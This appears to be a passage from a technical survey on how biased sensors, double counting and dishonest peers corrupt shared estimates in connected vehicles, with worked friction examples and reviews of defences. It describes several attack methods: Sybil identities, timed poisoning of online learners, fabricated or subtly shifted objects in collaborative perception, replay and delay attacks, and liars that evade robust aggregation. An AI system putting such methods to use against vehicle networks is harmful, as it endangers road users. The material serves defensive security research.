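A constant offset doesn't average out. Suppose a software update makes every car's friction reading 0.10 too high on ice. Twenty cars cross the icy bridge, where the true friction is 0.20, and their reports average 0.30. A car that starts with an estimate of 0.80 and applies the Kalman filter to all twenty reports ends up at 0.306, with a standard deviation of 0.022. That is almost five standard deviations above the true value. The car predicts that it can stop from 100 km/h in about 130 metres, but it needs about 200. The reports don't look suspicious, because they scatter around 0.30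 about as much as the filter predicts.

Errors can also become correlated between cars that have never exchanged a message. Suppose two cars have independent estimates of the bridge's friction, each with a variance of 0.0044. Over the next hour the sun changes the road, and each car's filter adds 0.01 to its variance to allow for the change. Both estimates miss the same change, so their errors now have a covariance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.69. The average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.0122, but a calculation that assumed independence would give 0.0072. Forsling and colleagues call this source of correlation "common process noise".

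Engineers can't find such correlations by comparing how large each sensor's errors usually are. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example in which two sources make their largest errors in perpendicular directions, yet one component of the first source's error has a 90% correlation with a component of the second's. Graf concludes that engineers need to measure both sources' errors at the same moments. For friction, they could drive two cars over a test track whose grip is already known.

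### A correct reading in the wrong place

A report about the bridge is useful only if the receiver knows where and when the sender took the reading. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 200 metres in about seven seconds. If it sends a reading that long after taking it, and its software stamps the reading with the time of sending and looks up the car's position for that time, ice on the bridge may appear on the map 200 metres further on. In the earlier Gaussian process example, two reports of 0.20 lowered the prediction 200 metres away only to 0.73. If both reports carry this error, the prediction for the bridge itself is 0.73.

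Collaborative perception needs much finer accuracy. To place a peer's detections on its own map, a car needs the peer's *pose* (its position and heading). If the heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 metres from the peer appears almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position. For a car 1.8 metres wide, shifted across its width, the reported outline has an overlap score of only 0.35 with the real one.

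Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, added random errors to the cars' poses in V2X-Sim, a simulated benchmark, and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalizes false detections. One model's score fell from 90 to 85 as the standard deviation of the position error rose from zero to 0.6 metres. The score of a second model, which corrects each car's pose by aligning its features with those of a roadside unit, fell from 91 to 82 at a standard deviation of 1 metre.

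Another model on the same benchmark lost 6.4 points when it used only the car's own sensors. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a position error of about half a metre seems able to cancel most of the benefit of cooperation.

The correction gained only about one point at every error level where Zhao and colleagues tested both models. They suggest the gain is small because the simulation gives the roadside unit an exact position, which the uncorrected model can already exploit. They did not test this explanation by adding error to the unit's position. Real units are imperfectly calibrated, so they treat robustness results from this kind of simulation as upper bounds.

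The loss is similar on real recordings. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* tested its method with irregular delays of around 300 milliseconds and added pose errors. When the pose errors grew from 0.1 metres and 0.1° to 0.5 metres and 0.5°, the score under the strict overlap test fell by about 7%, from 0.634 to 0.589.

Both tests drew the errors at random around zero, as did *CoST* (2025), which reports strong resistance to them. *V2VLoc* (2025) instead used errors from a laser-based positioning system and found that detection performance differed from performance under random noise. Real positioning errors depend on the surroundings. Several cars that pass the same confusing row of buildings may therefore all be wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging their reports won't correct the object's position.

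Some remedies need extra information from the sender. *RSSA* (2026) uses the uncertainty that each car's positioning system reports for its pose. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers multiplied the reported uncertainty by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. A positioning system with an undetected fault could understate its error by far more than this test covered.

Training can help without any such information. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition*, by Hao, Yu and colleagues, describes a winning entry that learned to recover objects' true positions from deliberately disturbed ones. Training with errors may lower performance, though. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the two models trained this way scored about 5 points below a model trained on clean data, even when the poses were exact.

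### Counting the same report twice

Suppose two cars start with the same estimate for the bridge, 0.80 with a variance of 0.04, and hear the same report of 0.20. Each now has an estimate of 0.32 with a variance of 0.008. If one sends its estimate to the other, and the receiver treats it as independent evidence, the precisions add up to 125 + 125 = 250. The estimate stays at 0.32, but the variance falls to 0.004 without any new information, because the receiver has counted both the report and the starting estimate twice.

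The error grows quickly if the cars keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this circular reasoning and describes two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates. Each robot uses a Kalman filter to combine the estimate it receives with its own, but the filter ignores the correlation between them. In the bridge example, the receiver's precision after each message is the sum of the last two precisions, so it grows like the Fibonacci numbers. The last two columns show what happens when the latest receiver then gets a new, independent report of 0.20.

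| Messages exchanged | Variance | Gain for the new report | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.44 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.21 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.006 | 0.319 |

After ten messages the car is practically unable to learn from a correct report.

Forsling and colleagues show the same effect in a traffic simulation. A truck and a car track a van approaching a junction and exchange estimates of its position. Combining the estimates as if they were independent works fairly well at first. As the double counting builds up, the variance becomes too small, the filter gives new measurements too little weight, and the estimated path overshoots when the van turns left. The team adds that even this simple method might do little harm if the vehicles exchanged estimates only rarely.

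### Covariance intersection

The standard remedy is *covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It combines two estimates with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ by the rule

- 1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂
- *m* = *P*(*ωm*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*m*₂/*P*₂)

where *ω* is a number between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes the resulting variance smallest. The ordinary rule gives both precisions full weight. Here the weights add up to 1, so evidence that both estimates contain counts only once. For the two cars on 0.32, every choice of *ω* gives a variance of 0.008.

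The method never understates the variance, however strongly the two errors are correlated. In the formula for combined variance, the weights are now *K* = *ωP*/*P*₁ and *L* = (1 − *ω*)*P*/*P*₂. The true variance is largest when the correlation is 1, and the standard deviation is then *K*√*P*₁ + *L*√*P*₂. This equals *P* times a weighted average of 1/√*P*₁ and 1/√*P*₂. The square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares, so the true variance is at most *P*²(*ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂), which equals *P*.

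The proof for covariance intersection requires both estimates to be unbiased and their stated variances to be large enough. The method therefore does not correct the bias from the software update, which made every reading 0.10 too high.

Its caution reduces precision when the evidence really is independent. The table compares the resulting variances for two cars that each start with a variance of 0.008.

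| What the two cars have in common | Correct variance | Assuming independence | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate and report | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Starting estimate only | 0.0044 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With ten fully independent cars, the correct variance would be 0.0008, but covariance intersection would give 0.008. A single faulty reading of 0.80 would then move the estimate 44% of the way towards 0.80, instead of the 7% it would move with the correct variance.

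For a single quantity such as friction, covariance intersection set to minimize variance keeps the more precise estimate and discards the other. The method is more useful when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one car knows a van's position with a variance of 1 m² along the road and 9 m² across it, while a car on the side street has the opposite values. Covariance intersection gives 1.8 m² in each direction. Independent errors would allow 0.9 m², but the total of 3.6 m² over both directions is still far below the 10 m² that each car has alone.

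In 1,000 runs of the junction simulation, the methods that combined estimates had similar position errors for most of the route. They differed mainly in their stated variances, which covariance intersection made too large and the independence assumption made much too small during the turn. Forsling and colleagues recommend less cautious methods for that set-up.

### A road that nobody checks

In the cases so far, the fleet would eventually get new evidence that could correct its mistake. But a fleet can also act on a false belief in a way that keeps it from getting that evidence. This example uses invented numbers to show how.

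The bridge route takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 15. A car that finds the bridge blocked has to turn back, and its trip takes 40 minutes. If the probability of a blockage is *p*, the expected time by the bridge is 10 + 30*p* minutes, so a car should take the bridge only if *p* is below 1/6.

The probability *p* that the bridge is blocked is normally 0.01. Then a peer mistakes a shadow for a barrier and reports the bridge blocked. If its detector recognizes 90% of real blockages and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads, Bayes' rule raises *p* to 0.48. Every car then takes the detour, so none sees the bridge and *p* stays at 0.48 indefinitely.

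A single car could correct the error by driving across, because its report of a clear road would lower *p* to 0.08. But no car has a reason to go, because each calculates that the bridge would take 24 minutes on average, 9 more than the detour. If 100 cars a day use this route, the fleet loses 500 minutes of travel time a day because each car makes a sensible choice for its own trip. A planner that considered how the information would help the other cars would send one across to check.

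The false belief can even grow stronger. Suppose the software also treats an empty road as a sign of closure, because in past data a day without traffic was 20 times as likely when a road was blocked. After one day of detours, *p* rises from 0.48 to 0.95. But the bridge is empty because the fleet is avoiding it, and it would be just as empty if it were open, so the correct factor is 1, not 20. The software can make this correction only if it has a record of its own routing decisions.

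If a peer reports a blocked road as clear, the next car to arrive discovers the mistake, though sometimes through an accident. False warnings usually last longer because cars that heed them don't gather the evidence that would correct them. For example, a car that slows down for a bridge wrongly reported as icy won't brake hard enough to measure the road's real grip.

Letting old reports expire limits the damage. If *p* halves every day without a new observation, it falls to 0.12 on the second day and the cars try the bridge again. A roadside camera corrects the mistake sooner because it keeps observing the bridge whatever route the cars take. The US Department of Transportation's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) recommends roadside sensing as an independent check on vehicles, although mainly as a defense against cyberattacks.

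Common tests are poorly suited to finding such loops. Hu and colleagues note that evaluation in this field still relies mostly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline protocols. An offline test replays recorded drives, so a false belief can't change where the cars go or what they see next.

### Which remedies need a report's history?

Covariance intersection and expiry dates can be used without knowing where a report came from, but most of the more precise remedies for double counting require some of the report's history.

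The simplest way to avoid counting a report twice is to give every original report an identifier and pass on the reports themselves, so that a receiver can discard duplicates. This is practical for 20-byte friction reports but harder when agents send estimates that already combine many reports. Forsling and colleagues think that keeping track of which sensor supplied what quickly becomes impossible in a large vehicle network.

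If agents know what two estimates have in common, they can subtract it, as the Bayesian committee machine does with a shared starting estimate. For two cars that share only their starting estimate, this gives the correct variance in the table, 0.0044.

Partial knowledge of the correlation also helps. *Split covariance intersection* applies the cautious rule only to the part of each error that may be correlated. If half of each car's variance of 0.008 is known to be independent, the combined variance is 0.006. Inverse covariance intersection assumes that any correlation comes from shared information, but the agents don't need to know which information. The federated Kalman filter is designed for common process noise and handles shared information poorly, so engineers have to know which of the two is causing the correlation.

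*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents, where possible, send *innovations*, the differences between new measurements and the sender's predictions. Innovations are closer to independent than complete estimates are. The book also recommends monitoring whether new measurements differ from predictions by more than the stated variances allow, which requires no history. In the circular example, the squared differences over the next twenty reports would average more than twice the filter's predicted value, which would expose the overconfidence. But if every sensor reads 0.10 too high, the new reports agree with the estimate and the monitor does not detect the error.

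When cars share sensor errors, the useful part of a report's history is the type of sensor and software that produced it. Suppose 90 cars with one type of sensor report an average of 0.30 from the icy bridge, and 10 cars with another type correctly report 0.20. The plain average is 0.29. If errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each type and none between types, the best weights are 57% for the first group and 43% for the second, which lowers the estimate to 0.26. This is still too high, but the ten accurate cars have over four times the influence they had in the plain average.

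## What can a dishonest peer do to an agent that believes it?

Two honest peers have reported ice, bringing the car's friction estimate for the bridge down to 0.267, with a variance of 0.0044. A third peer now reports 0.80 and claims a variance of 0.001, a tenth of what the honest peers stated. The Kalman gain is 0.0044/(0.0044 + 0.001) = 0.82, so the estimate jumps to 0.70. The car now calculates that it can stop from 100 km/h in about 56 metres, but on the ice it needs almost 200.

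Much of the damage comes from the variance the liar claimed. If the liar had claimed 0.01, as the honest peers did, the same report of 0.80 would have moved the estimate only to 0.43. The false precision also makes the lie hard to undo, because the car would need another 50 honest reports of 0.20 to bring its estimate below 0.30.

A receiver can protect itself by assigning variances according to the type of sensor, regardless of what the sender claims. It can also reject reports that are too far from its prediction. The false report of 0.80 is about seven standard deviations from the filter's prediction at that point, while the first honest report of ice was only 2.7 away. A limit of three standard deviations would have rejected the false report and accepted the honest one.

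That check's result depends on which report arrives first. If the lie arrives while the car still believes the bridge is dry, it matches the car's estimate exactly and cuts the variance from 0.04 to about 0.001. The first honest report of 0.20 is then almost six standard deviations from that estimate, and the same check rejects it.

### Small lies that add up

A dishonest peer can stay within any such limit and still shift the estimate gradually. Suppose a server tracks the friction on the bridge with a step size of 0.1 and ignores reports more than 0.20 away from its current estimate. The bridge is icy, and the estimate starts at the correct value, 0.20. The dishonest peer sends two reports for every honest one. Each of its reports is 0.20 above the current estimate, so each raises the estimate by 0.02.

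After 14 lies and six honest reports, the estimate is 0.41. The next honest report of 0.20 is now outside the limit, so the server ignores it and every honest report after it. Another 20 lies take the estimate past 0.80.

Every false report in this sequence passed the check. A thaw would also raise the reported friction gradually, so the server can't reject reports just because they change slowly. It would have to detect that one peer's reports are always higher than everyone else's, which requires a record of each peer's past reports.

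### One sender with many identities

*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) defines a *Sybil attack* as one in which a single attacker spreads false messages under many invented identities. On the bridge, ten invented cars that each report 0.80 with an ordinary variance of 0.01 have the same effect as the single report with a variance of 0.001. They raise the estimate to 0.70, even if the receiver sets all the variances itself.

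A dishonest peer can also defeat comparisons between peers by inventing identities. The median of two honest reports and ten false ones is 0.80, so robust aggregation helps only if most of the apparent senders are real and honest.

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, tested false identities and other attacks in simulated traffic. Each run lasted one hour and had 1,870 vehicles. In the runs with attacks, a fifth of the vehicles were attackers, and 150 of the honest ones adjusted their speed to the messages they received. The run without attacks had 66 collisions, compared with 76 in the run with false identities and non-existent "ghost" vehicles and 105 in the run with false speed reports.

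The ten extra collisions are weak evidence that false identities caused harm, because the team ran each case only once and four other kinds of attack produced fewer collisions than no attack. The 39 extra collisions with false speeds are harder to attribute to chance. But the team had switched off message security, and the simulator's safe-speed check was off whenever a car was obeying a message-based command. The totals therefore give little indication of how often real cars would crash.

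In one recorded sequence, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later. In another, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so an honest car began to move. That car truthfully reported its own motion, and a third car set off in response. A check for false content would not have flagged the message the third car acted on, because that message was true.

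Digital signatures would not have prevented either sequence if the attacker had valid credentials. As Gaber and colleagues point out, a signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its content is true. Credentials do make Sybil attacks harder if one car can't obtain many of them.

### How long a lie lasts

With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a lie's weight falls below 1% of its original value after 90 further reports, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. With a factor of 0.99, this takes 459 reports. Without forgetting, the lie keeps its full weight, although more data dilute its influence.

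How long those reports take to arrive depends on traffic. Ninety reports take nine minutes at ten a minute, but three months on a road where one car reports each day.

A lie about one place can also distort an agent's predictions for other places. In the earlier model of friction and temperature, a false report of 0.80 friction at −2 °C raises the predicted friction for every bridge at −4 °C from 0.30 to 0.60.

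Summer data may not correct a false report about frost. A forgetting rule that preserves what the fleet knows about frost through a mild season also preserves the false report, until cars report from freezing roads again. Language-model agents that save peers' messages as text face a similar problem.

### Poisoning a learner as it learns

*Poisoning* is supplying false data to change what a system learns. The order of the false data usually matters little against a batch learner, but it can decide the outcome against an online learner that discounts old reports. The table shows the final estimate after 95 honest reports of 0.20 and five false reports of 0.80.

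| Position of the false reports | Batch average | Online, forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First five of 100 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Last five of 100 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

An attacker who knows when the victim will reach the bridge can therefore do far more damage with the same five lies. Timing also mattered in the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), where attacks designed around the order of the data performed significantly better than attacks that ignored it.

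That paper and *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) both distinguish two settings. In the *semi-online* setting, false data enter a stream, but only the model at the end of training matters. In the *fully online* setting, the model is in use throughout training, so every prediction matters. The approaching car is in the second setting, because a peer's lie may cause a crash before its effect on the model fades.

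An online attacker is at a disadvantage because it must choose each lie before it knows which honest reports will follow. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies attackers that know neither the future data nor the process that generates them. In experiments, their attacks still came close to the best possible results, and the paper proves an upper limit on how much an attacker loses by lacking this knowledge.

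The lack of hindsight hurts defenders more than attackers, because an online defence has to accept or reject each report on arrival. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) analysed four standard defences and derived conditions under which they resist or allow rapid poisoning. How well the defences worked against a realistic attacker depended on how easy the learning problem was. For friction estimates, an easy case might be a road where honest reports differ by only 0.02, because a very narrow limit on accepted values would then exclude most harmful lies without excluding honest cars.

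Stored data have their own weakness. A lie that survives inspection keeps its full weight until somebody finds it and retrains the model.

### Inventing and hiding objects

In collaborative perception, where cars share data, a dishonest peer can give another car a false picture of its surroundings. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) was the first comprehensive study of this threat. In its simulated scenes, three to five cars shared data, and one of them tried to make a victim detect a vehicle that did not exist or miss one that did.

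| What the cars share | Success at inventing a vehicle | Success at hiding a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The criterion for inventing a vehicle was lenient, since any overlap between a detected object and the intended position counted as a success. The last row shows an advantage of object lists, because a liar can add an entry to its own list but can't delete the entries that other cars send.

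The team also recorded eight scenes with three real cars on a test site and ran the attacks on those recordings. In one scene, the driving software stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. In another, it failed to detect an approaching vehicle in time while merging and reported a collision, which happened only in the emulation.

The same paper proposed a defence, CAD, in which each car shares a map marking space as free, occupied or unknown. The software raises an alarm if a detected vehicle stands in space that another car sees as free, or if an occupied area contains no detected vehicle. The paper reports that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with under 3% false alarms, but the breakdown by type of attack shows 81% to 84% for the paper's main attacks.

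CAD can detect a conflict only if at least one honest car sees the area. In the simulated scenes, honest cars together saw 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Identifying which car lied is harder than detecting the conflict. The team suggests a majority vote, which fails if honest cars are outnumbered. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also use such checks to get an honest car's data excluded.

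### Moving a real car by half a metre

An invented vehicle is a large anomaly, so a map of free space can expose it. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested in three stages what an attacker could achieve by slightly shifting the apparent position of a real vehicle.

The first stage used single frames, each from one sensor cycle. The attacker tried to shift a vehicle's detected position by 0.5 to 2 metres. An attempt succeeded if the detected outline had an overlap score above 0.5 with the intended false position. The success rate was 75% to 94% on simulated data, depending on how the victim merged features, and 76% on real recordings.

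In the second stage, the attacker could shift a nearby vehicle's apparent position by at most 0.5 metres per frame for three consecutive frames. The victim's tracking software combined the shifted positions, producing an error of about 1.4 metres. Its prediction software then treated the shift as movement and projected it forward. For example, a false sideways speed of 1 metre per second moves a car's predicted position 2 metres to the side after two seconds, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

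The researchers counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases on simulated data, depending on the models and on what the attacker knew, and in 7% to 11% of cases on real recordings.

The third stage tested whether the false predictions changed how a car drives. In a driving simulator, the victim steered using data from its own sensors and from one peer, the attacker.

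- In 12 runs on a clear road, the attacker shifted a vehicle in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked without reason in nine of them (75%), losing about half its speed on average.
- In ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attacker shifted it out of the way. The victim braked late in four of them (40%), and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5.

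With so few runs, the true rates could range from about 43% to 95% in the first scenario and 12% to 74% in the second. The victim also had no honest peer whose data might have contradicted the attacker's.

### Why existing checks miss it

CAD raises an alarm only when the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. An invented car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide conflicts with free space over 8.1 square metres. If a real car of that size appears half a metre to the side of its true position, the conflict is a strip of only 2.25 square metres, which is too small to raise an alarm.

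Two other defences, LUCIA and MADE, check for unusual features. The feature map has about 140,000 locations, and the attack changes around 50 of them. A comparison over the whole map averages those changes with the unchanged locations, so LUCIA's trust score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Lowering the thresholds would produce more false alarms, because honest cars also misplace objects by half a metre. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds of the defences in the table so that 5% of clean cases triggered an alarm. A defence that flagged cases at random would therefore detect 5% of the attacks.

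| Defence | Single shifts of 0.5–2 m, simulated data | Shifts up to 0.5 m per frame, simulated data | Shifts up to 0.5 m per frame, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 6% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

PoseGuard, the team's own defence, first selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path. It then compares each object's position in the merged data with its position according to the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the features each vehicle supplied for the small area around that object. Restricting the comparison to this area makes the attack's signal three to nine times as strong relative to normal variation.

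The first two steps also reduce false alarms. If the software ran the final test on one honest object ten times a second, with independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average.

An attacker could evade PoseGuard by weakening the attack. In single-frame tests on simulated data, a weaker version still succeeded 42% to 68% of the time, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of those attempts. The researchers describe PoseGuard as a mitigation that does not fully prevent the attack.

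The attack assumes that the attacker is a registered participant with a valid identity, so authentication doesn't stop it. The attacker also needs full access to a perception model, which is realistic when every car runs the same model, since the attacker can study its own copy. The attack also succeeded in 87.5% of single-frame tests in which the victim used a different model that shared a common feature format. It requires a suitable vehicle near the victim, and the victim's software must have separate stages for perception, tracking and planning. The tests used academic software, mostly on simulated driving, and commercial systems may have checks that this software lacks.

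### True reports at the wrong time

An attacker can do harm without changing a message's content. *SafeCoop* (2025) distinguishes *relay* attacks, which hold back a genuine message, from *replay* attacks, which send an old one again. For example, an attacker could resend yesterday's honest friction report of 0.80 for a dry bridge after the bridge has iced over, and the report's signature would still be valid.

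Receivers can reject an old report by checking its timestamp. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a message resent while its timestamp is still valid can pass this check. Receivers can detect exact duplicates, but to catch less obvious repeats they must compare the message with other information about the road.

Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, tested the effect of delayed messages on a real car following a simulated one on a test lane. They reproduced the effect of an attacker who floods a roadside radio unit with network traffic, so that genuine messages arrive up to two seconds late. When the leading car sent only its current position, speed and acceleration, the follower crashed into it in seven of 13 attack scenarios, at delays of more than about one second. A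 second set of 13 scenarios, with three cars in a line, also produced seven crashes.

There were no crashes when the leading car also sent its planned motion for the next 16 seconds, which the follower could use as a forecast until the next message arrived. These messages needed about 44 kilobits per second, well within a typical share of the radio channel. The forecast is useless if the leading car brakes for an emergency, and it gives a dishonest leader more information to falsify.

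A peer can also slow down the receiver's computer. Detection software typically proposes many possible objects and then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates, so ten times as many proposals mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed that one peer's features can flood this step with plausible proposals. On a test vehicle's computer, a single frame took more than three seconds to process, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels more than 45 metres.

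Checks such as CAD don't help here because they examine the detected objects, which aren't ready yet. A deadline might help, since the car could fall back on its own sensors if the merged result is late, but it would then lose sight of anything that only its peers can see.

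## How far does robust aggregation protect an online learner?

Of three cars that have crossed the icy bridge, two correctly report a friction of 0.20 and a dishonest one reports 0.80. The mean of the reports is 0.40, twice the true value, but the median (the middle report in order of size) is 0.20. If the dishonest car reported 100 instead, the mean would rise to about 33 and the median would still be 0.20. But if two of the three cars were dishonest and both reported 0.80, the median would be 0.80.

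*Robust aggregation* means combining reports by a rule, such as the median, whose result a minority of false reports can shift only a limited distance. These rules work well when the honest agents mostly agree, but when they differ, a single liar can make an online learner lose a little in every round, whichever of these rules the learner uses.

### Six rules

Agents often send a list of numbers, such as the parameters of a model, so an aggregation rule has to work on lists as well as single values. Dong and colleagues compare the mean with seven robust rules, and five of these are enough to show the main ideas.

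- The *mean* adds up the messages and divides by their number. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that one Byzantine participant can corrupt it arbitrarily.
- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each number in the list separately. The result can be a combination that nobody sent: from (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) it produces (0, 0, 0).
- The *trimmed mean* drops the *q* largest and the *q* smallest values of each number and averages the rest. Here *q* is an estimate of how many participants are lying.
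- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. For the three lists above, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
- *Krum* scores each of the *n* messages by its total distance to the *n* − *q* − 2 messages nearest to it, and picks the one with the lowest score.
- *Centred clipping* starts from the previous result. It moves any message that is too far away to within a fixed distance of that starting point, then averages them all.

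The table applies the rules to five reports from the bridge. The honest cars send 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, and the liar sends 0.80. A second liar then replaces the car that sent 0.25, and a third replaces the car that sent 0.22. The engineers expect one liar throughout, so *q* is 1. Centred clipping starts from 0.25 and limits each message's distance from that value to 0.10.

| Rule | One liar | Two liars | Three liars |
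|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Median (either kind) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Centred clipping | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The trimmed mean fails with two liars because it removes only one of their two reports. Centred clipping appears to tolerate three liars only because this is a single round. If the same reports keep arriving, its estimate rises by about 0.02 a round until it passes 0.70.

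### How much room a liar has

Dong and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for all seven robust rules:

- |result − honest mean| ≤ *C* × *ζ*

where *ζ* is the largest distance between any honest message and the honest mean. The constant *C* depends on the rule and on the fraction of liars, *α*. If all the honest cars send exactly the same value, *ζ* is zero and the liars have no influence. If the honest reports spread out twice as far, the liars can do twice as much damage.

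For the trimmed mean, *C* is at most √(2*α*(1 − *α*))/(1 − 2*α*) if the engineers know the number of liars. For the geometric median, *C* is at most 2(1 − *α*)/(1 − 2*α*).

| Fraction of liars | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 49% | 35 | 51 |

Both limits become infinite when half the participants lie. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% liars.

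A guarantee of this kind doesn't ensure that the learner reaches the right solution. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that satisfies a similar definition for every possible draw of the data, yet turns learning into gradient descent on a different loss function. The learner then moves toward the minimum of that function, however much data it gets.

### A liar that copies an honest agent

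In Dong and colleagues' set-up, a server sends its current decision to all participants. Each honest participant takes one gradient step on its own loss and returns the result, and the server combines the results into the next decision. As before, only the honest participants' losses count towards the regret. These losses may differ between participants and change in any way over time, within limits on their slope and curvature.

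The paper uses an example with three participants, the third of which is the liar, to show what can go wrong. The first has a loss of ½(*w* − *σ*)², so its ideal decision is +*σ*. The second has a loss of ½(*w* + *σ*)², so its ideal decision is −*σ*. The best shared decision for these two is 0, where their average loss is *σ*²/2.

Suppose the decision starts at +*σ*. The first participant is already at its ideal and sends *σ*. The second takes a step of size *η* towards its own ideal and sends *σ* − 2*ησ*. The liar copies the first and sends *σ*. Two of the three messages are identical, so the median is *σ* and the decision doesn't move. The same happens in every later round. The average loss at *σ* is *σ*², which exceeds the best possible by *σ*²/2, so after *T* rounds the regret is *σ*²*T*/2.

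Suppose two honest cars share one prediction of the friction coefficient, but one drives on dry asphalt (0.80) and the other on ice (0.20). The best compromise is 0.50, and *σ* is 0.30. If the liar copies the dry car, a prediction that starts at 0.80 stays there, and the regret grows by 0.045 a round, reaching 45 after 1,000 rounds. A prediction that starts at 0.50 also moves towards 0.80. With a step size of 0.5, it goes to 0.65, then 0.725, and so on.

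The plain mean would have done better against this particular lie, settling at 0.60 with a regret of only 0.005 a round, because it gives the icy car a third of the weight while the median gives it none. A median can also miss ice when every car is honest. If six cars report 0.80 from dry roads and four report 0.20 from icy ones, the median is 0.80. A rule that discards outliers will also discard the report of the first car to find ice on a bridge, because that car is always in a minority.

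The example is not a special case. Dong and colleagues prove that with a step size that shrinks like 1/*t*, the regret of gradient descent with any of these rules is at most

- a constant + a multiple of ln *T* + (2/*μ*)*C*²*σ*²*T*

where *μ* measures the curvature of the losses and *σ* now limits how far an honest gradient can be from the honest average. Without liars, a server can use the plain mean and the last term disappears. With liars, smaller steps don't remove it. They shrink the honest participants' progress and their disagreement in the same proportion, so the liar keeps the same share of control over where the decision goes.

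The three-participant example shows that no analysis can replace the linear term with a slower-growing one, but the size of the linear term is less certain. In the friction example, the formula allows a regret of up to 0.72 a round with the trimmed mean, 16 times what the liar caused.

### Why no outlier test can catch it

The copied message is not an outlier because an honest participant sent the same message, so any test that rejects the copy also rejects the original. A server could refuse exact duplicates, but the liar could change the last decimal place, and honest cars on the same road often send nearly identical messages.

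A cleverer rule can't solve the problem either. Suppose the current prediction is 0.80 and the server receives 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50. One honest car may be on a dry road and the other on ice, with the liar copying the dry one. The best shared prediction is then 0.50. Or both honest cars may be on dry roads, with the liar pretending to be on ice, and the best shared prediction is then 0.80. If the liar keeps up its behavior consistently, the server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must make the same predictions in both. A constant prediction of 0.65 has a regret of about 0.011 a round in either case, and any other constant prediction does worse in one of them.

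*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for agents that work on a joint task. It pairs two environments so that any algorithm's regrets in them add up to exactly *K* after *K* rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least *K*/2 in at least one of them.

These arguments depend on lasting differences between honest agents. If the server knew that all honest cars were on the same road, the message from the car supposedly on an icy road would be evidence of a lie or a fault.

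### What momentum changes

Dong and colleagues also study the case in which honest participants have no lasting differences, because each one's loss in every round is drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution. Regret then compares the learner's expected loss with that of the best fixed decision.

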